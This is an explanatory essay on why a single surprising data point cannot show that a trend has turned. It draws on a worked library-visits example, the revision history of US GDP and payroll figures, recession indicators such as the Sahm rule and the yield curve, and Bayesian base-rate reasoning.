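# Claims that a trend has turned, based on one data point: how often they hold and how to test them

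## What a trend-reversal call claims and what one observation can show

A trend-reversal call is a public claim that a series of measurements has changed direction or pace. The series might be a country's output, the temperature at the Earth's surface or the test scores of successive AI models. Some calls claim that growth has turned into decline. Claims that growth has sped up or stalled also count, because they rest on the same kind of evidence, a run of older figures and a new one that departs from them. These claims depend mostly on the new figure, and there are no later figures to check it against.

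In an invented example, a town library's yearly visitor totals over eight years, in thousands, are 13, 13, 15, 19, 19, 23, 25 and 25. In year nine the total is 32, and the local paper reports that library visits are taking off.

A trend, in the definition of the textbook section *Time series patterns*, is a long-term increase or decrease in the data, and it need not be a straight line. For the library a straight line does well enough:

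y = a + bt + e

Here y is the count, t the number of the year, a the starting level and b the slope, meaning the growth per year. The last term, e, is whatever the line leaves over. Fitting the line to the first eight years by least squares gives a = 10 and b = 2, and every count lies exactly one thousand above or below it. Those leftovers are noise: variation that does not come from the trend, such as a wet summer or a door counter that missed people. (For a series that grows by a steady percentage, the same model works with the logarithm of y in place of y.)

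The line gives 28 for year nine, so the new count is 4 too high. The newspaper compares 32 with last year's 25 and gets a jump of 7, which looks more dramatic partly because year eight fell below the line. In a foreword to NHS Improvement's *Making Data Count* (2022), a guide for English health managers, Adam Sewell-Jones warns against comparing two points, because the comparison doesn't show managers the trend or how much the data vary naturally. Before year nine, the library's year-to-year changes were 0, 2, 4, 0, 4, 2 and 0. A reader who looked only at the newest pair would have announced a stall in years two, five and eight, although the series was growing by two thousand a year throughout.

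### Four explanations of the same point

The count of 32 may be noise, meaning that nothing about the library changed and the usual small accidents all pushed the count in the same direction. That explanation is a stretch here, but not absurd. If the old trend continues, the next count should fall within a 95% prediction interval of about 24.4 to 31.6, and 32 is just outside it.

Or perhaps the library in the next town closed for a year of repairs and its readers came over. This would be a one-off deviation, a real departure from the trend that does not last. Such a deviation may vanish at once or fade. *On the Nature and Types of Anomalies* (2020), a review of unusual patterns in data, describes the fading kind as a "temporary change", which starts abruptly and gradually returns to the regular level.

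If the neighbouring library closed for good, the series has a level shift. The extra readers stay, and the count keeps growing by two thousand a year from a higher starting point. A slope change would occur if, for example, a new housing estate were filling up street by street, so that each year brought more additional visitors than the year before. Both are breaks, because both alter the series permanently. But "taking off" describes only the slope change, and a town council that plans a new reading room because it believes visits are taking off will have overbuilt if the change is a level shift.

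To see why the count of 32 cannot choose among these, add a term for each to the model. Let d be a deviation in year nine only, s a step that lasts from year nine onward, and k an addition to the slope that starts after year eight. In year nine the model then reads

32 = 28 + d + s + k + e

so that d + s + k + e = 4. This is one equation with four unknowns. All of the 4 could be noise, or all of it new slope, or any mixture. In year ten the terms come apart, because d has dropped out, s still counts once and k counts twice.

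| Explanation of the 32 | Year 10 | Year 11 | Year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| One-off deviation, gone after a year | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| One-off deviation, fading by 30% a year | 32.8 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Level shift | 34 | 36 | 38 |
| Slope change | 38 | 44 | 50 |

Later counts will look the same whether the deviation was noise or a real effect that vanished within the year, so they can't show which it was. Somebody has to check for a temporary cause, such as the neighbouring library being shut.

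Statisticians have long known the general form of this result. In *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, Chen and Liu (1993) worked with four kinds of disturbance: a one-period outlier, a temporary change, a level shift, and a shock that affects later values through the series' dependence on its past. They estimate the size of each from the forecast errors from that point on, weighted by the pattern that kind of disturbance should leave. When the disturbance falls on the last observation, there is only one error to use, and all four estimates equal it, so they write that it is "impossible to empirically distinguish" the type. They don't cover slope changes, but the library equation shows that the same problem arises there. According to the manual for IMSL's *Time Series Analysis and Forecasting* routines, the software labels an outlier at the final observation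 "unable to identify".

The date of a break is also uncertain, even with later data. Atkinson et al. (1997), in *Detecting shocks*, insert an outlier, a level break or a slope change at each date in turn and measure how much the fit improves. They note that a large level break at observation 16 would also show up, more weakly, at 15 and 17.

In the strict sense, a trend reverses when growth turns into decline, and economists define such reversals in a way that requires waiting for later data. *Dissecting the Cycle* (Harding and Pagan, 1999) sets out the standard algorithm for dating business cycles. A month is a candidate peak only if the series was higher that month than in each of the surrounding months, generally five on either side, and the decline that follows must last at least six months. So nobody can identify a peak in the month it happens, however sharp the next fall. The rule is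 meant to screen out what Harding and Pagan call "false turning points", movements too brief or too small to count.

### Three ways a call fails

The call can fail if the figure is later corrected. Suppose that after the newspaper prints its story, a branch turns out to have reported its visitors twice. The corrected total is 29, which leaves nothing to explain. Publishers of statistics treat such corrections as routine. The Cabinet Office's *Statement on Revision Policy* (2019), which covers that British department's official figures, notes that initial estimates often change as more complete information comes in.

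The figure may also be right while the conclusion is wrong. If the library really did have 32,000 visitors but the next year's count is 30,000, back on the old trend line, then the trend had not turned and the call was a false alarm. *Uncertainty in official statistics* (2024), an article on the work of Britain's statistics regulator, distinguishes "specific" uncertainty, which lies in the estimates themselves, from "contextual" uncertainty, which lies in the inferences a user may draw from them. A published margin of error covers only the specific kind, so even an exact count can mislead about the trend.

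The third danger is that somebody replaces the measure. In year ten the library installs sensors that ignore staff and people returning from a phone call outside, and the count drops by a fifth. If the librarians recalculate the earlier years on the new basis, the bump in year nine may shrink or disappear. If they don't, the old series ends, and no later observation can show whether the newspaper was right.

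Official trend estimates can change even when the raw figure and the measuring instrument stay the same. Seasonal adjustment splits a series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and an irregular remainder. Whiting and Zhang, of the Australian Bureau of Statistics, explain that which component absorbs a disruption depends on whether it is treated as an outlier, a trend break or a seasonal break. In its *Guidance on time series treatment in the context of the COVID-19 crisis* (2020), Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, advised national agencies to treat the first crisis figure as at least a one-period outlier, and to relabel it as a transitory change or a level shift once further observations justified that. According to the guidance, treating a figure as an outlier implicitly assumes that the underlying trend is unaffected, and changing the label can lead to revisions of the series.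 So an official trend line that has not bent at its end partly reflects a statistician's provisional choice.

### When one observation is enough

A single case can refute a claim that something is impossible or never happens. If the library's director had said that the building could never take more than 30,000 visitors in a year, the count of 32,000 would refute this, provided that the count is right. It would show only that the building can take 32,000 visitors in a year, not whether it will do so again.

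A single observation can also establish that *something* has changed, if it lies far enough outside all past variation. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) measured how often this happens by simulation in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*. They generated 10,000 artificial series of 80 observations each, changed the slope at the end, and tested each new observation at the 1% level. When the change in slope per period was at least four times the standard deviation of the noise, the first observation after the break triggered the test more than 90% of the time. When the change was twice the standard deviation, reaching that rate took two observations. However, the simulated forecasts were based on 80 observations from before the break, while the library has only eight. The test also detects only a departure from the old line, so an outlier of the same size would trigger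 it just as easily.

The Eurostat guidance stated on 26 March 2020 that the turning point for the EU economy could be clearly determined. This judgment relied on knowledge of the pandemic, since most of the crisis data did not yet exist, so it is not an example of a turn identified from one data point. The guidance also warned that future observations would be needed to determine the shape of the shock, which might include a second quarter worse than the first.

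One point cannot supply a new slope by itself. Castle and colleagues show that a forecaster can calculate one from a single forecast error, but only by assuming beforehand that the error came from a trend break and that the new trend has a particular form. In much of their work, that form is a bend that flattens with time, with the additions to the forecast growing in proportion to log 2, log 3, log 4. For the library, this bend gives about 36.3 for year ten and a straight line gives 38, yet the count of 32 fits both perfectly. They caution that if the error was really an outlier, a mismeasurement or a step, the adjusted forecasts could be worse than the original ones. They therefore prefer to use two errors, so that the second can help check what type of change occurred.

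In *Forecasting UK Inflation over 2021–2024*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2025) applied this procedure to the British price index month by month, without using later data. In April 2021 prices were about 0.8% above the old trend, roughly four times the model's typical error. They corrected for the miss as a one-off and kept the old trend. Prices in May were also higher than forecast, and a bent trend then fit both months and forecast prices well up to September.

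The estimate of the last trend break, in October 2023, rested on one observation, and the break held. The success was real, but the setting was favourable. The same series had already broken three times in about two and a half years, so it was reasonable to assume a fourth break. The estimate was also imprecise. It was −0.0105 with a standard error of 0.004, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.003 and −0.018. Whether through luck or good judgement, the first estimate was close. With data up to March 2024 it moved only to −0.011, while the standard error fell to 0.0013.

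### The questions to ask, in order

Anyone who makes or judges a trend-reversal call needs to answer five questions in order, because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones pointless.

1. Which series is it, and against what baseline? The library's surprise is 7 against last year and 4 against the line. Harding and Pagan give a more serious case: subtract a flexible, smoothed trend from American output and a "recession" appears between late 1994 and early 1996, in the middle of what commentators were calling the longest peacetime expansion. The purpose counts too. As the Government Statistical Service's *Communicating quality, uncertainty and change* observes, a short-term change that is material to one user may be noise to another.

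2. How firm is the figure? It may be a first estimate, and its publisher may have a record of changing first estimates by more than the surprise itself. A new instrument or a new definition in the same year should stop the discussion until someone has worked out its effect.

3. How common are breaks in series of this kind? This is the base rate. The same odd figure is better evidence of a turn in a series that breaks every few years than in one that has run straight for decades.

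4. How surprising is the point, given the past scatter? The answer depends on having seen enough scatter. The health service guide NHS's *Making data count The Essentials* asks for at least 15 data points before anyone relies on the limits that should contain about 99% of the data. With eight, the library's 32 is odd enough to look into and not much more.

5. What would confirm the call, and what would count against it? The newspaper can commit itself before the next count arrives. A figure near 38 would support a take-off, one near 34 a step, and one near 30 nothing lasting. If the count comes in at 36, the sensible course is to wait for year eleven, when the step and the new slope imply totals eight thousand apart.

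## How often turning points announced from economic data are later revised

Economics has the best record of which claims of a trend reversal held, because economists keep the old figures when data are revised. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia maintains an archive of American statistics as they stood at successive dates since the 1960s. A researcher can take the numbers a forecaster had in November 1990 and compare the forecaster's conclusion with the current version of the same series.

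Much of this research concerns gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all final goods and services a country produces. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes an "advance" estimate about a month after each quarter ends, then second and third estimates at monthly intervals. Every September it revises its figures for several earlier years, and about every five years it also changes definitions and methods. It states quarterly growth at annual rates, so a 1% fall from one quarter to the next is reported as a fall of about 4%.

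### Error and news

The advance estimate of GDP is partly a forecast. Dynan and Elmendorf (2001) report in *Do Provisional Estimates of Output Miss Economic Turning Points?* that the Bureau of Economic Analysis generally had three months of provisional data on retail sales and housing starts at that stage, but only two on construction, foreign trade and inventories. It had to project the rest, and projections that extend the recent trend are least accurate when the trend has just turned.

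A later figure can differ from the first one for two reasons, and they have different consequences for anyone making a call. Let p be the first estimate and x the figure on which the bureau eventually settles. Perhaps the first estimate is the final figure plus a random mistake, u:

p = x + u

The revision then only removes the mistake. Or perhaps the first estimate is the best forecast anyone could have made from incomplete data, and the final figure adds news, v, that nobody had at the time:

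x = p + v

Suppose that growth averages 3% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that errors in first estimates have a standard deviation of 1 point. A first estimate of −1% is 4 points below average. If revisions remove error, only 2²/(2² + 1²), or 80%, of that shortfall should remain, so even before any revision is published, the best guess for the final figure is −0.2%. If revisions add new information, the best guess stays at −1%, though the final figure may be well above or below that.

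The evidence suggests that most revisions to American GDP are news, meaning they reflect new information rather than mistakes in the early estimates. Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf (2024) reach this conclusion in *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*, the bureau's newest full study. Between 1999 and 2022, revisions to real growth (growth after removing inflation) from the advance to the latest estimate averaged zero. That average alone doesn't show that the revisions were news, since random mistakes would average out too.

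In a stricter test, Dynan and Elmendorf asked whether information available at the time could have predicted the revisions. Financial markets, consumer sentiment and the latest change in growth each helped predict them, but together they cut the standard error of the forecast by only about 5%. So a reader can do little better than accept the first estimate and allow a wide margin of error.

Lubik and Titcomb (2026), in *How Data Revisions and Uncertainty Affect Monetary Policy*, find that final growth figures since the 1960s have been 0.45 percentage point higher on average than the first ones. Part of that gap reflects changes in what the bureau counts, such as its decision in 1999 to treat business software as investment. Dynan and Elmendorf calculate that such comprehensive updates raised average growth in their sample by 0.30 percentage point a year. These revisions change the measure,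 as the library's new door sensors did in the earlier example, rather than correcting a mistake or adding news about the economy.

### How far the GDP figures move

Fixler and colleagues (2024) found that the advance estimate of real GDP growth differs from the second estimate by an average of 0.45 percentage point, ignoring sign, from the third by 0.58 point and from the latest by 1.21 points. The third estimate still differs from the latest by an average of 1.19 points, so waiting two months for it before making a call gains almost nothing. Most of the revision comes with the annual and five-yearly updates.

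The bureau's more recent review, *The Reliability of BEA Statistics* (2026), extends the record to 2024 and puts the average revision from first to third estimate at 0.52 point. These early revisions were already a small part of the total, and the review reports that they have more than halved since 2010–2014. One likely reason is that in 2015 and 2016 the Census Bureau began delivering early figures on trade and inventories, which replaced projections. The average revision to export growth between the advance and second estimates fell from 1.69 points to 0.42.

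Revisions from the advance estimate to the latest one have a standard deviation of 1.56 percentage points. If they follow a normal distribution, as the 2024 study's tests suggest for a closely related set of revisions, 90% of them fall within about 2.6 points either way. A first estimate of 1% growth is therefore compatible with a later figure between −1.6% and 3.6%.

On the direction of change the record looks much better. In the 2024 study the sign of the advance estimate matched the sign of the latest one 97% of the time. But that score is for GDP in current dollars, which rises with prices as well as with output and so rarely falls. (The bureau's summary sheet *Comparisons of Revisions to Real GDP* (2023) gives 95% and applies it to real GDP, although the study it cites also measured current-dollar GDP.)

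Real output also rarely falls. In an earlier edition of the bureau's study, Fixler, de Francisco and Kanal's *The Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* (2021), the advance estimate was negative in only six of the 92 quarters tabulated from 1996 to 2018. An analyst who always said "growing" without looking at the data would have agreed with the advance estimate 93% of the time.

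Most trend-reversal calls concern a change of pace, and early estimates are less reliable on this. The 2024 study doesn't measure it. The most recent edition that does seems to be the bureau's undated sheet *Comparisons of Revisions to GDP*, which covers 1983 to 2009. The early estimates correctly showed whether GDP was speeding up or slowing down 72% of the time. Fixler and Grimm (2005), in *Reliability of the NIPA Estimates of U.S. Economic Activity*, had found 74% for 1983 to 2002. Guessing at random would be right about 50% of the time, so the estimates are informative, but they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

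A change of pace is much harder to judge than a change of direction because it is the difference between two growth rates, and revisions to either rate affect it. Dynan and Elmendorf find that the average revision to growth between 1968 and 2000 was 1.7 points. If revisions to neighbouring quarters were independent, the average revision to the change in growth should be √2 times as large, or 2.4 points. The actual figure was 2.5, because the revisions tended slightly to go in opposite directions. The same problem arises in any field when someone compares the newest growth rate with the one before it.

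A call can hold even when the figure behind it is heavily revised. Real GDP grew by 4.4% in the third quarter of 2025, and the advance estimate for the fourth quarter was 1.4%. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* lowered it to 0.7%, and the third estimate (2026) lowered it to 0.5%. The revisions cut the estimate by nearly two thirds, but anyone who had used the advance figure to announce a sharp slowdown in growth was still right.

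A revision of the same size mattered more for 2022. Published figures had shown US output falling in both the first and second quarters, which met a popular definition of a recession. In September 2024, the Bureau of Economic Analysis changed the second quarter from a fall of 0.6% to a rise of 0.3%, as BNN Bloomberg reported in *US post pandemic economic growth revised higher in annual update* (2024). The definition no longer applied, more than two years after the event. The change of 0.9 point was smaller than the average revision from the advance estimate to the latest one. According to the bureau's *2024 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2024), revisions for 2019 to 2023 averaged 0.3 point and rarely changed whether a quarter showed a rise or a fall. But when growth is close to zero, a revision of ordinary size can reverse the reported direction.

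### Late 2008

First estimates can also understate a real turn. In January 2009 the Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that output fell at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. A month later it published *Real GDP Declines 6.2 Percent in Fourth Quarter* (2009). The bureau explained in a technical note that new census figures had lowered its estimate of inventory investment. It also lowered its estimate of exports. The third estimate, in March, was −6.3%. The 2021 study by Fixler and colleagues, which drew on a further decade of updates, puts the worst quarter of the period at −8.4%.

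The first figure clearly showed that the economy was shrinking, but the low point was harder to identify. In the third estimates, the last quarter of 2008 was slightly worse than the first quarter of 2009, a sign that the worst might be over. The annual update in July 2009 made the first quarter of 2009 the worse of the two, which suggested that the economy had kept deteriorating into 2009. It was also the first to show a significant contraction in the third quarter of 2008. In today's figures, the last quarter of 2008 is again the low point, now by a wide margin.

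Later figures made the US recessions of 2001 and 2007–09 look deeper than they had at the time, and made the 2007–09 recession look shorter. Fixler and colleagues cite work by Galvão and Kara, who found that revised British GDP figures show fewer and shorter recessions than the early figures did.

### Payrolls

The monthly count of American jobs moves markets more than most statistics, and it undergoes a different kind of revision, called the benchmark revision. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the count each month from a sample of employers. Once a year it compares the March estimate with a nearly complete count from unemployment-insurance tax records and corrects the level.

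Two recent benchmark revisions to US job totals were large. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) cut its total for March 2024 by 598,000 jobs, or 0.4%. For March 2025, it first estimated a cut of 911,000 (*Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)*, 2025), then made a final cut of 862,000, or 0.5% (*CES Benchmark Announcement*, 2026). The average revision over the previous ten years had been 0.2%. In August 2026, the bureau published a much smaller preliminary estimate for March 2026, a cut of 79,000, or 0.1%. The final figure is due in February 2027.

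A 0.1% revision to the level of employment can be a large revision to its growth, which is what matters when judging a trend. The unrevised data showed employers adding only 211,000 jobs in the year to March 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *US Job Growth Marked Down 79,000 In Preliminary Estimate*, a Bloomberg report. The benchmark removes more than a third of that gain and lowers the monthly average from 17,600 to 11,000.

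Revisions can also reverse the apparent change from one month to the next. Before its benchmark revision, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had published gains of 256,000 jobs for January 2024 and 236,000 for February, which looked like a mild slowdown. The revised gains are 119,000 and 222,000, so monthly job gains nearly doubled.

Lubik and Titcomb find that payroll revisions, unlike GDP revisions, come in clusters in the same direction, which makes them partly predictable. The preliminary benchmarks fit this pattern, having lowered employment in seven of the past eight years. Even so, economists surveyed by Bloomberg in 2026 expected an increase of 183,000 and were wrong about the sign. The preliminary benchmark can also have the wrong sign. The one for 2018 was a gain of 43,000, but the final figure was a loss of 16,000, according to a table compiled by the news service MNI (2025).

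### What happens to the calls themselves

These are all revisions to figures. A few studies examine the conclusions that people could have drawn from them at the time.

Dynan and Elmendorf begin with a recession that the early growth figures did not show. When the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee met in November 1990, it had growth figures for the first three quarters of 1.7%, 0.4% and 1.8%, which indicated a sluggish economy that was still growing. The revised figures are 5.1%, 0.9% and −0.7%, and a recession had begun in July. The transcripts show that the committee was unsure whether the economy was still growing and gave weight to anecdotes about slowing business, which in this case were more useful than the national accounts.

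Dynan and Elmendorf tested whether 1990 was typical by comparing advance estimates from 1968 onward with the figures as they stood in 2000. Revisions tended to be lower than usual around business cycle peaks and higher around troughs, as one would expect if early estimates miss turns. But there were so few cycles that the result had a wide margin of error. They therefore looked at all quarters and found that the bureau tended to revise growth down when the economy was slowing and up when it was speeding up.

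That finding needs some care because the revision is itself part of the final change in growth, so the two would move together even if every first estimate were a perfect forecast. The prediction test is better evidence, and it showed a gain of about 5%. Lubik and Titcomb, using data up to 2025, found no clear pattern of revisions in the year before each recession. First estimates certainly miss turns, but it is much less certain that a reader could correct for this in advance.

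Turning points are harder to identify when they depend on an estimated trend. Central banks often use the output gap, the difference between actual output and the level the economy can sustain. Nobody observes that level, so economists estimate it, often by fitting a trend. In *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time* (2002), Orphanides and van Norden applied a range of standard methods to American data as available at each past date, and compared the results with estimates from the complete series. To separate the effect of data revisions from that of missing later observations, they also ran the methods on the final figures, cut off at each date.

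Revisions to the estimated output gap were about as large as the gap itself, and they persisted for long periods. Most of the revision came not from changes to the underlying data but from the end of the trend line, which shifts as later observations arrive. According to Dynan and Elmendorf's summary, an earlier version of the work found that real-time estimates were severely biased, particularly around turning points.

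The library from the previous section shows how this happens even when no count is revised. It had 32 thousand visitors in year nine. Suppose a straight line is fitted to all ten years once year ten's total is known. If that total is 30 thousand, year nine lies 3.0 thousand above the line. If it is 38 thousand, the line tilts upward and year nine lies only 0.7 thousand above it. How far year nine appears to exceed the trend therefore depends on a total that isn't available until a year later.

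Formal rules for dating recessions have a better record. In *A Comparison of the Real-Time Performance of Business Cycle Dating Methods* (2008), Chauvet and Piger assembled unrevised data on employment, industrial production, sales and personal income to see which turning points two such rules would have identified over about thirty years. One was an algorithm that looks for local peaks and troughs, like the one Harding and Pagan describe. The other was a Markov-switching model, in which the economy alternates between expansion and recession, each with its own average growth. They used the model to calculate the probability that the economy was currently in recession, and called a recession only after that probability had stayed above 80% for three months in a row.

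Both rules identified every recession in the sample and raised no false alarms. They were also faster than the official committee, mainly in recognising when a recession had ended. The result is impressive, but the sample contained only four recessions, and anyone choosing a rule today already knows what those recessions looked like. The three-month requirement probably contributed to the accuracy, because it prevents a single bad month from producing a call, though it also delays calls a little.

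### Two alarms without a recession

The two best-known recession indicators in the United States both gave an alarm in the early 2020s, and no recession followed either of them.

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed the Sahm rule in 2019 as a trigger for automatic payments to households. It gives a signal when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest value in the previous twelve months. Unemployment was 4.0% in May 2024, 4.1% in June and 4.3% in July. The average for those months was 4.13%, compared with a low of 3.6% in the preceding year. The difference was 0.53 percentage points, so the July figure, released in early August, triggered the rule by a margin of 0.03 percentage points.

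The Sahm rule signalled a recession in 2024, but the unemployment rate fell back to 4.1% by the autumn and output kept growing. From 1970 until then, the rule had given its signal early in every recession and at no other time.

Sahm had argued at the time that the signal probably overstated the danger. Unemployment can rise because employers cut jobs, or because the number of people looking for work grows faster than employers can hire them. The rule does not separate these causes. Job cuts are the main cause in most recessions, but in 2024 immigration and the aftermath of the pandemic had enlarged the labour force. Sahm also stressed that the rule describes a historical pattern, not a law of nature.

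The unemployment figure behind this false alarm was sound, but the inference that a recession had begun was wrong. Lubik and Titcomb cite the unemployment rate as a rare series that isn't revised in the way GDP is, although the agency does update its seasonal adjustment. The rise in unemployment was still a useful sign that the labour market was cooling. The later benchmark for March 2025 lowered the job total by 862,000, so the labour market had been weaker than it appeared to many of the people who dismissed the signal.

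The yield curve compares interest rates on government debt of different lengths. Long-term bonds usually pay more than short-term ones. When they pay less, the curve is inverted, which often means investors expect the economy to weaken and the central bank to cut rates in response. The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds fell below that on three-month bills in October 2022 and, apart from brief interruptions, stayed there until December 2024.

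Campbell Harvey, whose 1986 doctoral thesis established this version of the indicator, counted eight inversions before 2022, each followed by a recession. *Economic Forecasts with the Yield Curve* (2018), by Bauer and Mertens of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compared ten-year and one-year rates and found one exception, an inversion in the mid-1960s that was followed by a slowdown but no official recession. In the other cases, the recession began 6 to 24 months after the inversion. By that standard, the recession signalled in October 2022 should have begun by October 2024.

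As early as January 2023, Harvey also suggested that his own indicator was giving a false signal, partly because demand for workers was so strong that people who lost their jobs would soon find others. He added that because the indicator had become famous, companies might respond to an inversion by postponing risky investments, which could slow the economy a little and avoid a crash.

Both authors gave these explanations before the outcome was known, which makes them much more credible than excuses made afterwards. Still, people can find a reason why this time is different for nearly every alarm, including the correct ones, and I know of no record of how often such reservations turn out to be right.

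The count of eight out of eight includes the yield curve inversion of 2019, which was followed by a recession that began in February 2020. But the cause was a pandemic that no bond investor foresaw in 2019. A recession may have been coming anyway. If that case is treated as undecided, the record before 2022 is seven out of seven.

### The committee that waits

The Business Cycle Dating Committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation, sets the official dates of American recessions. It looks for a decline in economic activity that is deep, widespread and lasting, though strength on one criterion can partly make up for weakness on another. According to the 2021 study by Fixler and colleagues, the committee announces a peak only when it is confident that the decline would count as a recession even if activity started rising again at once.

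| Turning point | Month | Announced | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | March 2001 | November 2001 | 8 months |
| Trough | November 2001 | July 2003 | 20 months |
| Peak | December 2007 | December 2008 | 12 months |
| Trough | June 2009 | September 2010 | 15 months |

In November 2001 the NBER's Business Cycle Dating Committee announced that a recession had started in March. It later decided that the recession had ended that same November, so the announcement had come too late to help the government cushion the downturn. The delay lets the committee set dates that it doesn't revise, even though the underlying data keep changing. It chose the 2001 dates using monthly series such as employment as well as GDP, and only the latest GDP estimates agree with them.

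The committee took only four months to announce the February 2020 peak, because the collapse that followed was far larger than any previously recorded. The delay depends on how large the change is compared with the usual variation, as in the simulations by Castle and colleagues.

### The methods compared

All the recession methods below take the committee's dates as the truth, so the committee's own clean record is true by definition.

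| Method | Period | False alarms | Missed turns | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early GDP estimates, speeding up or slowing down | 1983–2009 | Wrong 28% of the time, both kinds of error together | Included at left | 1 to 3 months after the quarter |
| Two consecutive falls in GDP | 2001 and 2022 only | 2022, on the figures then published | 2001, on today's figures | About 7 months from the start of the first fall |
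| Markov-switching model | About 30 years, four recessions | None | None | Shorter than the committee's at troughs |
| Sahm rule | Since 1970 | One, in 2024 | None | Usually a few months into the recession |
| Yield curve, ten years against three months | Since the late 1960s | One, from 2022 | None | Negative: the alarm comes before the recession |
| Dating committee | 2001 and 2007–09 | None | None | 8 to 12 months for peaks, 15 to 20 for troughs |

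These results don't give a single failure rate for trend-reversal calls that can be applied to other fields. The same GDP releases were wrong about direction 3% of the time and about pace 28% of the time. The 3% figure is low in large part because GDP nearly always rises. With data of the same quality, direction would be much harder to get right in a series that rises and falls equally often.

An indicator can look more reliable when its false alarms are counted per month rather than per signal. The Sahm rule has produced one false alarm in more than fifty years of monthly readings, but that is roughly one in nine of its signals. Someone who has just seen a signal needs to know the share of signals that are false. Calculating that share from a monthly false-alarm rate also requires knowing how common recessions are.

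Even that share is uncertain, because recessions are rare. An indicator with a 31% chance of a false alarm each time would still be right eight times in a row about 5% of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). So the yield curve's perfect record before 2022 could not rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly one in three.

The studies here score every quarter, or every signal from a fixed rule, whereas newspapers and commentators choose which figures to announce and tend to choose startling ones. Nobody has collected all of those announcements and followed them up, so their failure rate is unknown even in economics. Other fields differ in how noisy their series are and how often real breaks occur, and few keep their old figures as carefully. AI researchers, for example, also revise their measurements, but their series are only a few years old.

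## Estimating the chance that the trend has turned

After a surprising figure, people want to know how likely it is that the trend has turned, but a statistical test gives the chance of seeing such a figure if the trend has *not* turned. The two are easy to confuse. When a figure falls outside a 95% prediction interval, the chance that the trend has turned may be 11% or 75%, rather than 95%, depending on how often series of that kind break.

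### From a surprising figure to a probability

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, connects the two. Let B mean that a break occurred at the latest release, and E that the new figure lies at least this far from the old trend. Then

P(B given E) = P(E given B) × P(B) / [P(E given B) × P(B) + P(E given no B) × P(no B)]

P(B) is the base rate, the chance of a break before anyone saw the figure. Suppose that breaks occur at 3% of releases. A figure this extreme appears in 60% of true breaks, since noise hides the rest at first, and in 5% of all other releases. Out of 1,000 releases, 30 contain a break, and 18 of those produce an extreme figure. The other 970 produce 48.5 extreme figures between them. So the chance that an extreme figure comes from a break is

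0.018 / (0.018 + 0.0485) = 0.27

The same calculation is quicker using odds. An extreme figure is 12 times as likely if the trend has turned as if it hasn't (60% against 5%), so seeing one multiplies the odds of a turn by 12, whatever they were before.

| Base rate | Odds before the figure | Odds after | Chance of a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 12 to 99 | 11% |
| 3% | 3 to 97 | 36 to 97 | 27% |
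| 20% | 20 to 80 | 240 to 80 | 75% |

The figure is equally surprising in all three rows, and only the history of the series differs.

The ratio of 12 needs as much care as the base rate, because large breaks are easier to detect than small ones. For the large slope changes in the simulations by Castle and colleagues, the ratio was about 90 (90% against 1%). With that ratio, a base rate of 3% gives a 74% chance that the trend has turned. But the 3% must then be the base rate for breaks of that size, which are rarer than breaks in general.

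The ratio of 12 is also an average over all figures beyond the limit, including those far beyond it, while the library's count of 32 was only just outside its interval. If the noise follows a normal distribution and breaks, up or down, are of one typical size, large enough to push 60% of figures past the limit, then a figure exactly at the limit is only 3.3 times as likely with a break as without one. With a base rate of 3%, such a figure raises the chance of a break to 9%, a third of what the headline calculation gives.

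One-off deviations lower the estimate further. Suppose that 4% of releases contain a real but temporary disturbance, such as the neighbouring library's year of repairs, and that such a disturbance is as likely as a break to produce an extreme figure. If noise alone still produces one 5% of the time, the chance that the trend has turned falls from 27% to 20%. There is a 27% chance of a one-off deviation and a 53% chance that the figure is noise, so the chance that something real happened, whether temporary or lasting, is 47%.

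### Counting past breaks

Most series have no known base rate, so anyone judging whether a trend has turned has to estimate one. The simple method is to gather comparable series, count the breaks that later data confirmed, and divide by the number of observations. The United States has had about eight recessions since 1970, so the base rate for the start of a recession is about 3.6% a quarter. The British price index that Castle and colleagues studied had broken three times in about 30 months, a rate of 10% a month.

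Mismatched time units cause many mistakes in this estimate. If trends turn at a rate of 12% a year, the monthly rate is only about 1%, so an analyst who applies the yearly rate to monthly figures will accept far too many claims that a trend has turned.

The definition of a break matters just as much. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI progress might unfold, keeps a wiki on the history of technological records, including periods when progress stopped. The record temperature for superconductors has one plateau in 110 years, and the record for light intensity has two in 74 years. Particle accelerators never stopped improving in 80 years, but their progress slowed markedly twice. Counting only full stops gives three breaks in 264 years, or 1.1% a year. Adding the two slowdowns gives 1.9%. All five episodes ended within the records, so counting each recovery as a break too gives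 ten breaks, or 3.8% a year.

Jumps are no easier to count. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events, across 37 technology trends, that each produced more progress at once than the old trend would have produced in a century. Five more produced between ten and a hundred years' worth. Another 48 departed from the best-guess extrapolation by at least ten years, but the trends were so unclear that Grace didn't find the departures remarkable. The count therefore ranges from 10 to 63, depending on how strict the criteria are.

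Whether a point looks like a break in the trend also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship size had been growing linearly or exponentially. Grace notes that the sizes of British warships, used as a stand-in for ships generally, fit a hyperbola better, a curve that steepens towards a vertical line. On that curve, the ship was 11 or 13 years ahead, and all the jumps in the two warship series, eight in one and eleven in the other, disappear. The *Great Eastern* also didn't start a new trend, since nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. A series of records can't fall, so it shows a one-off like this as a lasting step.

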